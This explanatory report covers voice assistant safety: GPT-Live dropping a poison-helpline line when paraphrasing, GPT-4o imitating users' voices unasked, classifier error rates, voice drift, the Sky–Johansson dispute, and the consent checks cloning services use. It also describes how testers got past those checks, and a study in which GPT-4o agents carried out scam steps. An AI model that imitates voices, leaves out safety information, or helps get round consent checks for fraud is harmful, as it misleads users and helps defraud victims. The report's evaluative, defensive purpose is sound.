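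GPT-Live also paraphrases the text that an application gives it to say, as OpenAI trained it to do. Suppose the text model writes, "Do not take these with alcohol. If you have already taken one, call this poison helpline." GPT-Live might say, "I'd skip the tablets tonight," which is sound advice but leaves out the helpline. The written answer would pass a moderation check, and the spoken one might too, since nothing in it is harmful. The developer would have to compare the two to catch the omission.

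An application can send GPT-Live background facts without asking it to say them. These facts can still influence its later replies, so OpenAI tells developers not to include secrets in them. Stopping the assistant's speech also doesn't stop work it has delegated to the text model. If a moderation check interrupts the assistant while the text model is placing an order, the order can still go through unless the application blocks it separately.

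The safety scores in the GPT-Live card come from tests with OpenAI's own text models, so they may not hold when an outside developer pairs GPT-Live with another company's model.

### Misses and false alarms

The GPT-Live card gives no miss rate, false-alarm rate or delay for the live checks. Its red teamers worked with the safeguards around the model switched off, so their findings don't show how well these checks work either. For GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted alongside its voice classifier results that its system disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary, which it called a matter of product quality and usability.

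Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely over a long call. Suppose the assistant speaks for a total of ten minutes during a call and software checks its speech every 100 characters, or about 90 times. If each check on harmless speech has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in the call is $1 - 0.999^{90}$, or 8.6%. Real errors would cluster in certain conversations, so fewer calls would be affected, but some users would get false alarms repeatedly. For example, a nurse who uses the assistant to practise difficult conversations about overdose might rarely finish one.

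OpenAI advises developers to test false alarms, slow or failed checks, and alarms that arrive while the assistant is speaking. It could publish results from the same tests for ChatGPT. The most informative figure would be the number of harmful words the user's speaker plays before the assistant stops, because it reflects every source of delay.

### Ending a call with someone in distress

A mother who has barely slept since her baby was born tells the assistant, "I just want to fall asleep and not wake up." She may be exhausted, suicidal or both. If a safety check flags her as suicidal, the assistant could show her a helpline number, which would do little harm if the check was wrong. It could also end the call, but that would cut her off just after she had said something frightening aloud.

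Suppose a million people call a voice assistant, and 1,000 of them are at risk of suicide. A moderation check catches 950 of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other callers, or 4,995 people, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. If the assistant responds to an alarm by offering a helpline, about 5,000 people get an offer they didn't need, whereas ending the call would cut off those people and the 950 who are at risk.

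The right threshold depends on the response. Let $b$ be the benefit of responding to someone at risk and $c$ the cost of responding to someone who isn't. A response is worthwhile if the probability of risk is greater than

$$\frac{c}{b + c}$$

If offering a helpline has a benefit of 50 and a downside of 1, it is worthwhile when the probability that the speaker is at risk is above about 2%, so an alarm that is right 16% of the time is good enough. Ending the call, however, may not help someone at risk. If its benefit $b$ is zero or negative, no probability is high enough to justify hanging up, so a more accurate check wouldn't solve the problem.

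Ending a call makes much more sense against misuse. If someone is extracting instructions for a pathogen, cutting them off removes the danger, and a caller wrongly cut off can usually call back with little harm done. A system that ended calls whenever a single risk score passed a fixed level would treat the person seeking pathogen instructions and the exhausted mother the same way.

Keeping the call open is hardest to justify when the assistant itself has started to encourage self-harm. The application has to stop the assistant's speech at once, but it doesn't have to end the call. It could mute the model and play a message written in advance, which wouldn't depend on the model that had just failed. It could then connect the user to a person or restart the conversation with stricter instructions.

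For conversations involving self-harm, OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's support flows to voice, including support from crisis helplines that experts had vetted. It doesn't say whether the higher-risk cases in which the system ends the call can include a suicidal user. In typed chat, a helpline number stays on the screen, but someone talking with the phone in a pocket won't see it, so the assistant should also say it aloud.

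### Teenagers and their parents

OpenAI trained GPT-Live to behave age-appropriately with teenagers and added further protections for them, though its launch announcement doesn't list those protections. Parents can use ChatGPT's parental controls to decide whether their teenager may use voice. If a conversation shows signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent, OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's.

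A parent who receives an alert can sit with the teenager, take away the pills or drive them to a hospital. Alerts don't help a teenager whose parents haven't linked an account, and they probably don't help one who borrows an adult's phone. Estimating age from the voice could help in the second case, but Stewart and colleagues found errors on short clips that make it a poor basis for contacting a family.

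A false alarm is also more serious here than an unwanted helpline number. A sixteen-year-old who was rehearsing a part in a play about suicide could face an awkward conversation with her parents. One who was talking about being afraid of her father could be in danger if he gets the alert, even if the alarm is correct. Unlike a check on speech, an alert doesn't have to go out within a second, so a trained person could take a few minutes to read the conversation first, and could contact an emergency service instead of a parent when home seems to be the problem. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement who or what makes that decision.

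## Keeping the assistant in its own voice

A filter that checks only transcripts will pass a harmless answer even if the assistant speaks it in the wrong voice. In rare cases during OpenAI's 2024 tests, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. Someone who asked about a train and heard the reply in her own voice would probably be frightened.

OpenAI also considered deliberate misuse, which its safeguards have to address along with accidents. If users could upload a clip of someone's voice for the model to imitate, a fraudster could have it read out a payment request in the voice of the victim's boss.

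### How the wrong voice gets in

In almost any recording, the person speaking at one moment is still speaking a fraction of a second later, so a model that learns to predict audio learns to continue in the voice it has just received. GPT-4o speaks in its preset voice by relying on this ability.

In a conversation, the model also has to predict whose voice comes next. Suppose a user says "So we finally got to the station, and" and then stops. The assistant could reply in the preset voice, but the recording could also continue with the user finishing her sentence. Training makes the reply far more likely. But speech models usually pick each piece of sound partly at random, so they occasionally pick an unlikely one. Once the model has produced a moment of speech in the user's voice, it continues from that speech too, which makes it more likely to keep using her voice. OpenAI doesn't explain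 the cause of the imitations in its system card, but this account fits the model's design.

Full-duplex models such as Kyutai's Moshi process the user's speech and their own as separate streams. This should help the model keep the speakers apart, but it still receives the user's voice. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) examines how these models' internal representations persistently encode who is speaking, whatever the person says. Disguising the user's voice before it reaches the model would limit the problem, because the model could then imitate only the disguised voice. However, this might also remove signs of age or distress that help the assistant respond well.

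An unwanted voice can also come from the training data. In the paper that introduced Moshi, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) tested this with a 16-second clip, the most frequent clip of about that length in their training data. An early version trained on the raw data reproduced the clip in up to 0.19% of 100,000 attempts with no prompt. When the researchers played it the first three seconds, it produced the rest at least 98% of the time. After they removed duplicates from the training data, the model never reproduced the clip. The test counted only exact copies, so it would have missed new speech in a stranger's voice.

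### Training and checking GPT-4o's voice

OpenAI created its preset voices with actors. It trained GPT-4o on answers in those voices, which makes the model unlikely to switch to another one. But OpenAI still listed unintentional voice generation as a weakness of the released model, so it added a classifier, a separate model that compares GPT-4o's output with the chosen preset voice as the speech is generated. If the voices don't match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation.

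The classifier is separate from GPT-4o, so it can work even when the model's training fails. But it needs some audio before it can judge a voice, so the user might hear a few words in her own voice before the call ends. OpenAI doesn't say how long this delay is. It reports the classifier's performance "over a conversation", so a deviation may have counted as caught even if the user would have heard some of it.

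In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every deviation in English and in other languages (a recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. The test set included speech in other preset voices, clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people.

A recall of 1.0 is impressive, but OpenAI doesn't say how many deviations the classifier was tested on. If it caught all of 100, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, since a classifier that misses 3% would catch 100 in a row about one time in 20. If it caught all of 1,000, its true miss rate could be as high as 0.3%.

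The recall also covers only what OpenAI calls "meaningful" deviations, a term it doesn't define. Some test cases may have been easy, because a recording of an unrelated man differs greatly from a female preset voice. The most relevant clips are those in which GPT-4o copied the user, and these would be even harder to detect if the user sounded like the preset voice. OpenAI doesn't score these cases separately.

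### How many alarms would be real

A precision of 0.96 on a test set doesn't mean that 96% of the conversations OpenAI cuts off contain a wrong voice, because deviations are much rarer in ordinary use.

To estimate the share of real alarms in ordinary use, one first needs the false-alarm rate, the share of normal conversations that set off the classifier. Let $d$ be the share of deviations in the test set and $p$ the precision. If the classifier catches every deviation, the false-alarm rate is

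$$f = \frac{d\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-d)}$$

OpenAI doesn't publish $d$. If half the test set were deviations, $f$ would be 0.04 / 0.96, or about 4.2%.

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains a deviation. In a million conversations, the classifier would catch all 1,000 deviations and wrongly flag about 41,600 of the other 999,000 conversations (4.2%). Only 1,000 of its roughly 42,600 alarms, or about 2%, would be correct.

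The result depends heavily on the makeup of the test set, as the same calculation with other values of $d$ shows.

| Deviations in the test set | False-alarm rate | Real alarms, at one deviation per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 2% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 0.3% |

At a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, the classifier would end about one in every 24 normal conversations, and users would surely have complained, so the real rate was probably lower. Deviations may have made up less than half of the test set, or its normal clips may have been unusually hard, such as ones where the preset voice whispers or laughs.

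Under the same half-and-half assumption, the precision of 0.95 in other languages corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5.3%, about a quarter higher than in English. The published figures are rounded, so the real gap could be larger or close to zero. A real gap would fit the unnecessary disconnections that OpenAI acknowledged in non-English conversations. Perhaps the classifier was trained on the preset voices mainly in English, so it was worse at recognizing the same voice speaking Portuguese.

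Cutting off too many calls may still be reasonable if the alternative is letting the assistant speak in someone else's voice. OpenAI could make false alarms less disruptive by muting the answer and generating it again in the preset voice, so the user would notice only a pause.

### Measuring whether a voice stays the same

Kyutai published a different kind of test for Moshi. Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker, then computed a speaker embedding for each segment of Moshi's speech. They compared each embedding with those of Moshi's first segment and the other speaker's first segment. They excluded segments that began in the first 15 seconds to avoid comparing Moshi's first segment with itself.

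Moshi's voice was closer to its own earlier voice in 10,249 cases (98.7%) and closer to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3%). Some of the 133 may be measurement errors, especially where the two voices were already similar. The share closer to Moshi's own voice was 98.4% for speech starting 20 to 25 seconds into the conversation and 99.3% for speech starting at 40 to 45 seconds. Défossez and colleagues concluded that training Moshi to use one consistent voice was enough to keep it stable.

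The test is good evidence for the first 45 seconds of a conversation. About 97% of the stretches counted started between 20 and 45 seconds in, so the test shows little about what happens later.

The test also measures only which of two voices Moshi's speech is closer to. If the speech scored 0.40 against Moshi's own reference and 0.35 against the other speaker's, it would pass even though it no longer sounded much like either. OpenAI's classifier would be more likely to catch such a change because it checks whether the output matches the preset voice.

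#### Longer conversations

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (October 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested four open models in conversations of up to ten minutes. They simulated 90 English conversations with each model, using a language model and text-to-speech to play a user who responded to what the assistant said. They then measured how similar each model's later voice was to its voice in the first minute.

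Moshi's voice gradually became less like the original, so the stability that Défossez and colleagues found did not last through longer conversations. The table below gives the average similarity scores for the other three models. The last column gives the scores after Kim and colleagues modified the models to cope better with long conversations.

| Model | Minutes 0–2 | Minutes 8–10 | Minutes 8–10, modified model |
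|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0.733 | 0.337 | 0.617 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.816 | 0.520 | 0.802 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.775 | 0.749 | 0.771 |

The voices of PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat drifted a long way, while MiniCPM-o 4.5's stayed nearly stable. However, the MiniCPM-o result covers only conversations that were still running. The researchers ended a conversation when the model failed to respond three times in a row, and two-thirds of MiniCPM-o's conversations had ended this way by the ten-minute mark.

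Kim and colleagues compared each voice only with how it had sounded earlier, so a falling score doesn't show that the model was starting to sound like the user. The model didn't necessarily sound like a different person, either. In the final minute, speech recognition software got about 98% of PersonaPlex's words wrong, and some models' speech broke down into noises that weren't words, so part of the drift was probably due to speech breaking down. Running Kyutai's comparison with the user's voice on the same recordings would show whether any of the drift was imitation.

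*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) suggests a possible cause. Its experiments link silence and gibberish to the model losing the opening material that sets it up, which happens as the conversation outgrows its memory. They link repetition to the model continuing its own recent output. The study concerns breakdowns in general and doesn't measure voice identity, but both causes could plausibly affect the voice. A model could lose the opening sample it takes its voice from, or copy a slightly wrong voice from one sentence into the next. Keeping the opening material and discouraging repetition reduced the breakdowns in tests of up to an hour, without retraining.

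Kim and colleagues retrained each model to behave in the middle of a long conversation as it reliably does in short ones. They also changed the model to keep about ten seconds of recent conversation in full and a single compressed token for roughly each second before that. Both changes mattered in longer calls. After 18 to 20 minutes, PersonaPlex scored 0.579 with both changes and 0.158 with the retraining alone.

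Compression can make the model lose information about what the user said. The original MiniCPM-o could repeat a fact from the start of a conversation at least 85% of the time, even after ten minutes of silence, but its recall was far lower with compression. Compression also leaves much less of the user's recorded speech for the model to imitate, though nobody has yet shown that this reduces imitation.

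#### What OpenAI published for GPT-Live

These findings don't apply directly to GPT-Live, because its developer has its own way of condensing long calls. In their study, Kim and colleagues used GPT-Live-1 only in a follow-up test, where it played a user who murmurs and interrupts.

GPT-Live complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default during red teaming. This is encouraging because the safeguards were switched off, so a classifier blocking bad output can't explain the result. But OpenAI didn't publish a figure for either risk or state in the system card whether GPT-Live has a voice classifier like GPT-4o's.

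Red teaming is also a poor way to find a rare accident. A tester who asks for an imitation and gets a refusal learns how the model handles requests, but not how often it imitates the user's voice unasked. If that happened once in 1,000 conversations, testers who held 500 conversations would have a 61% chance of missing it. They would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of encountering it. Developers could simulate that many conversations and check them automatically, as Kyutai did for Moshi.

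### When the preset voice resembles someone

A classifier that compares the output with the preset voice can't detect a problem with the preset voice itself. In May 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, sounded like her. Such a classifier would not have flagged an assistant that was set to use Sky and spoke in that voice.

Johansson had played an AI system in the 2013 film *Her*. By her account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked her to voice ChatGPT in September 2023, and she declined. He contacted her agent again two days before OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, and on the day of the release he posted the single word "her". Lincoln Daily News' *Scarlett Johansson says OpenAI chatbot voice 'eerily similar' to hers* quotes her as saying that her closest friends could not tell the voice from her own. She hired lawyers, who asked OpenAI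 how it had made the voice. Fortune (2024) reported her statement that OpenAI then "reluctantly" agreed to take Sky down.

OpenAI maintains that Sky's voice belongs to another actress, who used her natural speaking voice, and that it never intended the voice to resemble Johansson's. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the company's casting directors issued a call on May 10, 2023, and received more than 400 submissions within a week. The chosen actors recorded their voices in June and July. Altman first spoke with Johansson on September 11, about becoming a sixth voice alongside the five that OpenAI had already cast. OpenAI released those five, including Sky, on September 25. It paused Sky on May 19, 2024, saying it did so out of respect for Johansson's concerns.

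The two accounts agree that Altman approached Johansson twice but disagree about whether OpenAI wanted a voice like hers. OpenAI may have cast another actress before it contacted Johansson, and the resemblance may still have been strong, or even welcome.

A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, supports much of OpenAI's timeline. It drew on casting documents, recordings and interviews. The actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to her client. Post reporters listened to short recordings of the actress's first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky. This is strong evidence that OpenAI didn't build Sky from Johansson's recordings, although OpenAI supplied some of the documents.

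#### What the similarity tests found

Researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses at the request of the US broadcaster NPR, using several AI models that measure vocal similarity. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others were, according to Michigan Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). But the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as even more similar.

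The researchers also found that Sky was slightly higher in pitch and more expressive, while Johansson was slightly breathier. But their estimates of vocal tract length, which depends on the size of the throat, mouth and nasal passages, were identical for the two. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) describes a separate analysis that found no match between Sky and Johansson's real voice.

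These results can both be right, because two people can sound much more alike than most pairs and still be clearly different people. The Arizona team ranked Johansson against other actresses, while a test for a match checks whether two recordings come from the same person.

The 98% figure is also easy to overinterpret. Any voice compared with 600 actresses will have a dozen in the closest 2%. Johansson's rank is informative because listeners had named her before the test, and an actress picked at random would have only a 2% chance of ranking that high. But listeners may have thought of her partly because she had played an AI assistant, which Hathaway and Russell had not.

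Similarity tests can help establish whether Sky was a copy of Johansson's voice, and the evidence suggests it wasn't. The tests can't show what OpenAI intended. According to the NPR report, it is unknown whether Altman ever privately told the casting team to use Johansson as inspiration. OpenAI says he wasn't following the casting closely. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, made the decisions and said she hadn't known what Johansson sounded like.

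Proof that the voice belonged to someone else wouldn't necessarily settle a legal case either. In the 1980s, the singer Bette Midler refused to let Ford use her voice in advertisements, and Ford hired an impersonator. A US appeals court ruled in Midler's favour even though the voice wasn't hers. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that a jury would probably have to decide whether people could identify Sky's voice as Johansson's. He added that Altman's post and his repeated approaches would count against OpenAI.

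Researchers could test whether people recognise a voice by playing clips of Sky and similar voices to listeners who don't know where the clips come from, and asking who, if anyone, each voice sounds like. If many listeners named Johansson for Sky but few named her for the other voices, that would be better evidence than an embedding score. A developer could run the same test before releasing a new preset voice, using embeddings to find the famous people it most resembles. A strong resemblance wouldn't have to disqualify an actress who is using her natural voice, but the developer would know about it before deciding how to promote the product.

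## Cloning a real person's voice on request

OpenAI trains its assistants not to imitate their users, but it and several competitors sell voice cloning. A dental clinic can have its phone assistant speak in its receptionist's voice, and a man losing his speech to illness can keep a version of his own. A fraudster can use the same technology to phone a woman in her grandson's voice. To prevent such fraud, cloning companies mostly try to confirm that the person in the recording agreed to the cloning. Some require a spoken statement of consent and check that the voice matches the recording, while others have only asked the customer to tick a box.

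### How a short recording sets the voice

A speech model trained on many thousands of speakers has already learned how voices differ. A few seconds of audio can be enough to clone a new voice, because the sample only has to identify which voice to produce.

One method relies on the tendency that probably caused GPT-4o's accidental imitations. Suppose a clinic has a recording of its receptionist saying "We're closed on Mondays" and wants her voice to say "Your appointment is at three". The software gives the model both sentences as text, followed by the recording of the first. The model continues the audio, and the most likely continuation is the same woman reading the second sentence. Another method computes a speaker embedding from the recording and gives it to the model along with each new sentence. OpenAI doesn't say which method it uses, but its service automatically transcribes the sample,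 and the first method would need that transcript.

A clone copies features of the recording as well as the voice. OpenAI tells customers that its model reproduces the tone, pauses and habits in the sample, so a clone made from a calm lecture may sound oddly calm in a fake emergency. xAI warns in a developer manual titled *Custom Voices* that the clone will include any background noise.

OpenAI asks for at least five seconds of actual speech and recommends a recording of 10 to 60 seconds. xAI sets no minimum but recommends 90 seconds or more. Many voicemail greetings and short online videos would meet the lower limits, so almost anyone's voice is available to copy.

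### From a withheld tool to a product feature

OpenAI's Voice Engine, the text-to-speech model also used to convert test prompts to speech for GPT-4o, could clone a voice from a single 15-second sample. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and used it for ChatGPT's preset voices, according to *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024). In March 2024, the company previewed the cloning tool but chose not to release it widely because it could be misused.

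A small group of partners had been testing the voice-cloning technology since late 2023. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of a US health system, used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from a sample in a video for a school project. Partners had to get explicit, informed consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They were not allowed to build tools that let individual users create their own voices.

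OpenAI also thought the safeguards for any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

By December 2025, OpenAI was giving more companies access to cloning under the name Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) explained that OpenAI still limited the feature to eligible customers "to ensure safe use". When OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to developers in September 2026, companies that wanted a custom voice had to apply through its sales team. By late October, developers could also create a voice for GPT-Live from a written description, without a recording.

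| | Voice from a recording | Voice from a description |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create one | Customers that OpenAI considers eligible | All customers of its developer platform |
| What the customer supplies | A consent recording and a sample of up to 60 seconds | A written description |
| Check on the speaker | The voices in the two recordings must match | None, since there is no speaker |
| Limit per organisation | 20 voices | 100 voices |
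| Where it works | GPT-Live and OpenAI's other speech services | GPT-Live only |

Cloning a voice from a recording requires the speaker to read a fixed consent sentence in one of 16 languages. In the English version, the speaker says that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice model. The check fails if the speaker changes the wording. The same consent recording can be used for several attempts to clone that person's voice.

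This is a basic form of the first of OpenAI's two safeguards. The sentence is public and the customer uploads both files, so a matching pair doesn't show that anyone spoke live. Requiring customers to apply through sales may deter fraud more, because OpenAI then knows which company it is dealing with. A fraudster who could open an account with a throwaway email address would have much less to lose. The second safeguard, a no-go list, doesn't appear in OpenAI's instructions for custom voices.

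#### Voices made from a description

OpenAI's rules for voices that customers describe in words forbid children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. Customers can still specify accent, apparent age, pitch, raspiness and pace, so someone could describe a famous actress's voice without naming her, or end up with a voice like hers by accident.

A description contains far less information than a recording, so a single attempt is unlikely to produce a convincing copy, but customers can make many attempts. In the Arizona State University analysis of ChatGPT's Sky voice, about 2% of professional actresses sounded at least as similar to Sky as Scarlett Johansson did. If voices generated from descriptions varied as much as those actresses' voices, there would be a $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, chance that at least one of 100 would be that close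 to a particular target. That level of similarity was enough to start a public dispute, although it probably wouldn't fool Johansson's family. OpenAI could address this by comparing each new voice with those of prominent people before saving it.

### How xAI checks consent

In 2026, xAI began letting customers clone a voice for its text-to-speech service and live voice agents. Its announcement, *Custom Voices*, describes a two-stage check.

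First, the speaker reads a verification phrase aloud, and speech recognition software transcribes it in real time and checks that the words match. Second, xAI computes one speaker embedding from the verification clip and another from the full recording it will use for the clone. If the two are similar enough, xAI concludes that the same person made both recordings.

Each stage blocks a different kind of fraud, and a tick box would block neither. Suppose a fraudster has downloaded a podcast interview with a company director. If he reads the phrase himself and submits the interview as the full recording, the voices won't match. If he uses the interview for both stages, he will fail because the director never says the phrase.

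xAI says that the first stage confirms "intent and presence". It is reasonable evidence of presence, as long as the speech is live and human. A recording or a clone from another service might also produce the right words in the right voice, and xAI doesn't mention a test for synthetic speech in its announcement. A phrase that changed with every attempt would at least make it harder to prepare a recording in advance. xAI doesn't specify whether its phrase changes.

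How well the second stage works also depends on where xAI sets the similarity threshold. A low threshold might let a man clone his brother's voice, while a high one would reject honest customers who have a cold. xAI's announcement does not include error rates.

#### What a matching voice leaves open

The evidence of intent is weaker. In xAI's demonstration, the phrase is "My voice is my key", which doesn't mention cloning, xAI or the company that will use the voice. A person could read it aloud without realising what they were agreeing to. OpenAI's sentence is better because it mentions a synthetic voice model, which might alert someone who is being tricked into reading it. Microsoft goes further and requires speakers to state their own name and the name of the company that will use the recordings.

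None of these statements limits what the company may later make the voice say. If the dental clinic's receptionist records her voice and later resigns, the assistant could keep calling patients in her voice for years, even to tell them about price rises she would have refused to announce. Social Media Today asked what happens after an employee leaves when it reported on xAI's launch. Under xAI's system, a cloned voice belongs to the customer's team, which can delete it. The manual doesn't describe a way for the speaker to delete it.

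A more useful consent statement would include the purpose and an end date, and the company would have to renew it. Speakers could also get a link to withdraw their consent directly. These measures would help an employee who had changed her mind, although they would not stop a company that wanted to mislead people.

#### Exceptions to xAI's claim

xAI claims that customers can't clone a voice from an existing recording or clone anyone else's voice. Its other pages make the first part hard to take literally. According to xAI's *Clone your voice*, customers can either upload a short recording or make one in the browser. The speaker still has to read a passphrase, so this route may protect other people's voices even though the main recording already exists.

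The gap may be larger for enterprise customers. The manual describes how their software can create a voice by sending xAI a single audio file, and it mentions no verification phrase for this method. xAI may check these customers through their contracts or in some other way. If it doesn't, its protection against cloning someone else's voice depends on how carefully it chooses its enterprise customers.

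xAI also advertises cloning for people who have lost the ability to speak. Its check works for someone who records their voice before losing it, but the young patient in the Voice Engine trial could not have read the phrase fluently. A company that wants to help such patients needs a separate process, perhaps one in which a doctor and a family member confirm who is in an old recording. This would be slow, but few people would need it.

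In May 2026, xAI offered custom voices only in the United States, excluding Illinois. It didn't give a reason, but the speaker embeddings it uses to prevent fraud may fall under Illinois's consent rules for voiceprints. Those rules are meant to protect people's voices, but they may discourage companies from using one of the better checks on cloning.

### Checks at other companies

In March 2025, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, an assessment of six voice cloning products. It found that four of them lacked basic protection against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required customers to declare, by ticking a box or in a similar way, that they had the right to clone the voice.

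The other two had stronger checks. Resemble AI required customers to record the audio in real time, but the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer, as NBC Miami reported. Descript required a specific spoken consent statement, which is hard to fake without a clone of the voice. A fraudster could make that clone at a service with weaker checks, so the weakest services limit how much protection the stronger ones can offer.

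Most of the companies also knew little about their customers. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn's report on the assessment. Even Descript, which had a better consent check, would have had little information to give the police about someone who got past that check.

The table compares these checks with those of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft. The companies tested in 2025 may have changed their products since.

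| Company | Check on the speaker's consent | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Spoken statement naming the speaker and the company | Undated |
| OpenAI | Fixed spoken statement and a comparison of voices, for eligible customers only | 2026 |
| xAI, standard route | Spoken phrase transcribed in real time and a comparison of voices | 2026 |
| Descript | Specific spoken statement | 2025 |
| Resemble AI | Recording in real time, which testers bypassed with a played-back clip | 2025 |
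| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT | Customer's own declaration | 2025 |
| Speechify | Customer's own declaration, plus a script that users could ignore | 2025 and 2026 |

#### Speechify in 2026

In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. In the group's *Draft Complaint* (2026), law students from the University of California, Los Angeles, describe how they tested the company's product.

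Speechify now showed users a script to read aloud before it cloned a voice. But the students found that it accepted any speech, unlike the first stage of xAI's check, which required the words to match the script. Users could also skip the script by uploading an audio file, and then only had to tick a box declaring that they had the right to use the voice. The complaint calls the unenforced script deceptive, because people who saw it might assume that nobody could clone their voice without their cooperation.

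The students cloned the voices of a private individual and of a public figure who had not licensed the voice to Speechify. They then used cloned and ready-made voices to read messages modelled on known scams. In one, a boss asked an employee to buy gift cards. In another, a frightened grandchild asked for $5,000 bail and begged her grandmother not to tell her parents. Speechify produced all of the messages. Cloning came with a plan advertised at $19 a month.

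These are an advocacy group's allegations, and no court had tested them when the group filed the complaint. The students tested only whether the product would generate the audio, and didn't play it to potential victims. But anyone with an account can easily check the result on the script by reading the wrong words.

A company could also check the text that customers want a clone to speak. A filter would probably flag a tearful plea for bail money, but a screenwriter or a bank preparing a fraud-awareness course might submit the same lines. Instead of refusing every flagged request, the company could ask for more information about the customer before producing the audio.

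#### Lists of blocked voices

ElevenLabs has a policy of detecting and blocking attempts to clone the voices of certain public figures, which it calls "no-go voices". Such a system can compare the embedding of each uploaded voice with stored embeddings of those figures' voices. It doesn't need anyone's cooperation, and it can catch a customer who has got past the consent check.

In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone blocked voices it had detected and what share it had stopped in real time. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published her letters to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED. The share matters because a blocklist that stopped only half of all attempts would offer little protection against someone who kept trying.

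Such lists can protect only a limited number of people. Suppose that comparing a customer's voice with any one blocked voice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match. With $n$ names on the list, the chance of wrongly blocking an honest customer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n$$

if the errors are independent. With 1,000 names this is about 1%, but with 100,000 names it is 63%. A company can therefore block presidents and film stars, but it can't block everyone whose grandmother might answer the phone. Private people depend on the consent check.

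### Models that anyone can download

A consent check works when the company runs the cloning model on its own computers. The customer sends a recording, the company's software checks it, and the model produces speech only if the recording passes. If the company later discovers fraud, it can close the account and give its records to the police.

When a developer releases a model openly, users download it and run it on their own machines. The consent check is software separate from the model, so users can remove it. The developer doesn't receive the recordings, has no account to close and can't recall downloaded copies. A licence can forbid impersonation, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning fraud.

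Developers can still make misuse harder before release, for instance by leaving out the component that turns a recording into a new voice and supplying ready-made voices instead. This makes the model less useful to patients who want their own voices back, and a skilled user might be able to train a replacement for the missing component.

By September 2025, people with limited technical skill and money could get the tools for real-time voice cloning, according to research by the security company NCC Group that Hassan cites. A fraudster speaks into a microphone and the software converts his voice into someone else's during the call. He can answer questions and react to suspicion, which he couldn't do with a recorded message. Consent checks at commercial services are still worth having, since many fraudsters will take the easiest route, but these checks can't be the only defence.

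For the same reason, a voice is a poor way to verify someone's identity. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, it called for banks to stop using voices to authenticate customers, and Hassan's letters cite reports of cloned voices getting past banks' checks. Families can protect themselves by agreeing to hang up and call back on a known number whenever a caller who sounds like a relative asks for money.

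### Voice agents that carry out scams

With voice conversion, a person still has to make every call, but an AI voice agent could hold the conversation itself and make many calls at once. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang gave agents built on GPT-4o a web browser and instructions for scams such as taking over an account or transferring money. The researchers played gullible victims, then checked whether the agent had completed the task on the real website.

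The agents succeeded in 36% of attempts overall. The rate ranged from 60% for stealing Gmail login details to 20% for a bank transfer, which took many more steps on a complicated website.

Because the researchers played along, these figures measure whether an agent could carry out the steps once a victim believed it. They don't show how many people would believe it, so they can't be used to estimate how often real calls would succeed. Some of the agents' mistakes came from trouble navigating websites and mishearing information. Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes, so the 2024 rates are out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

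Such calls could be profitable even if very few succeeded. OpenAI charges five cents a minute for GPT-Live-1's voice, plus the cost of the text model behind it. If the total came to ten cents a minute, a five-minute call would cost 50 cents. A scam that took $5,000 from each victim would cover the cost of the AI if it succeeded once in 10,000 calls. The fraudster would also have to pay for phone lines and replace accounts that OpenAI closed, so a developer's monitoring could matter more than whether the model refuses any single request.

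A test of current systems would need to measure separately whether the model agrees to attempt the scam, whether it can complete the steps, and whether people believe it. Researchers can answer the first two questions without deceiving anyone. For the third, they could recruit volunteers who agree to receive test calls at some point over several months, and give them fictitious account details to protect.

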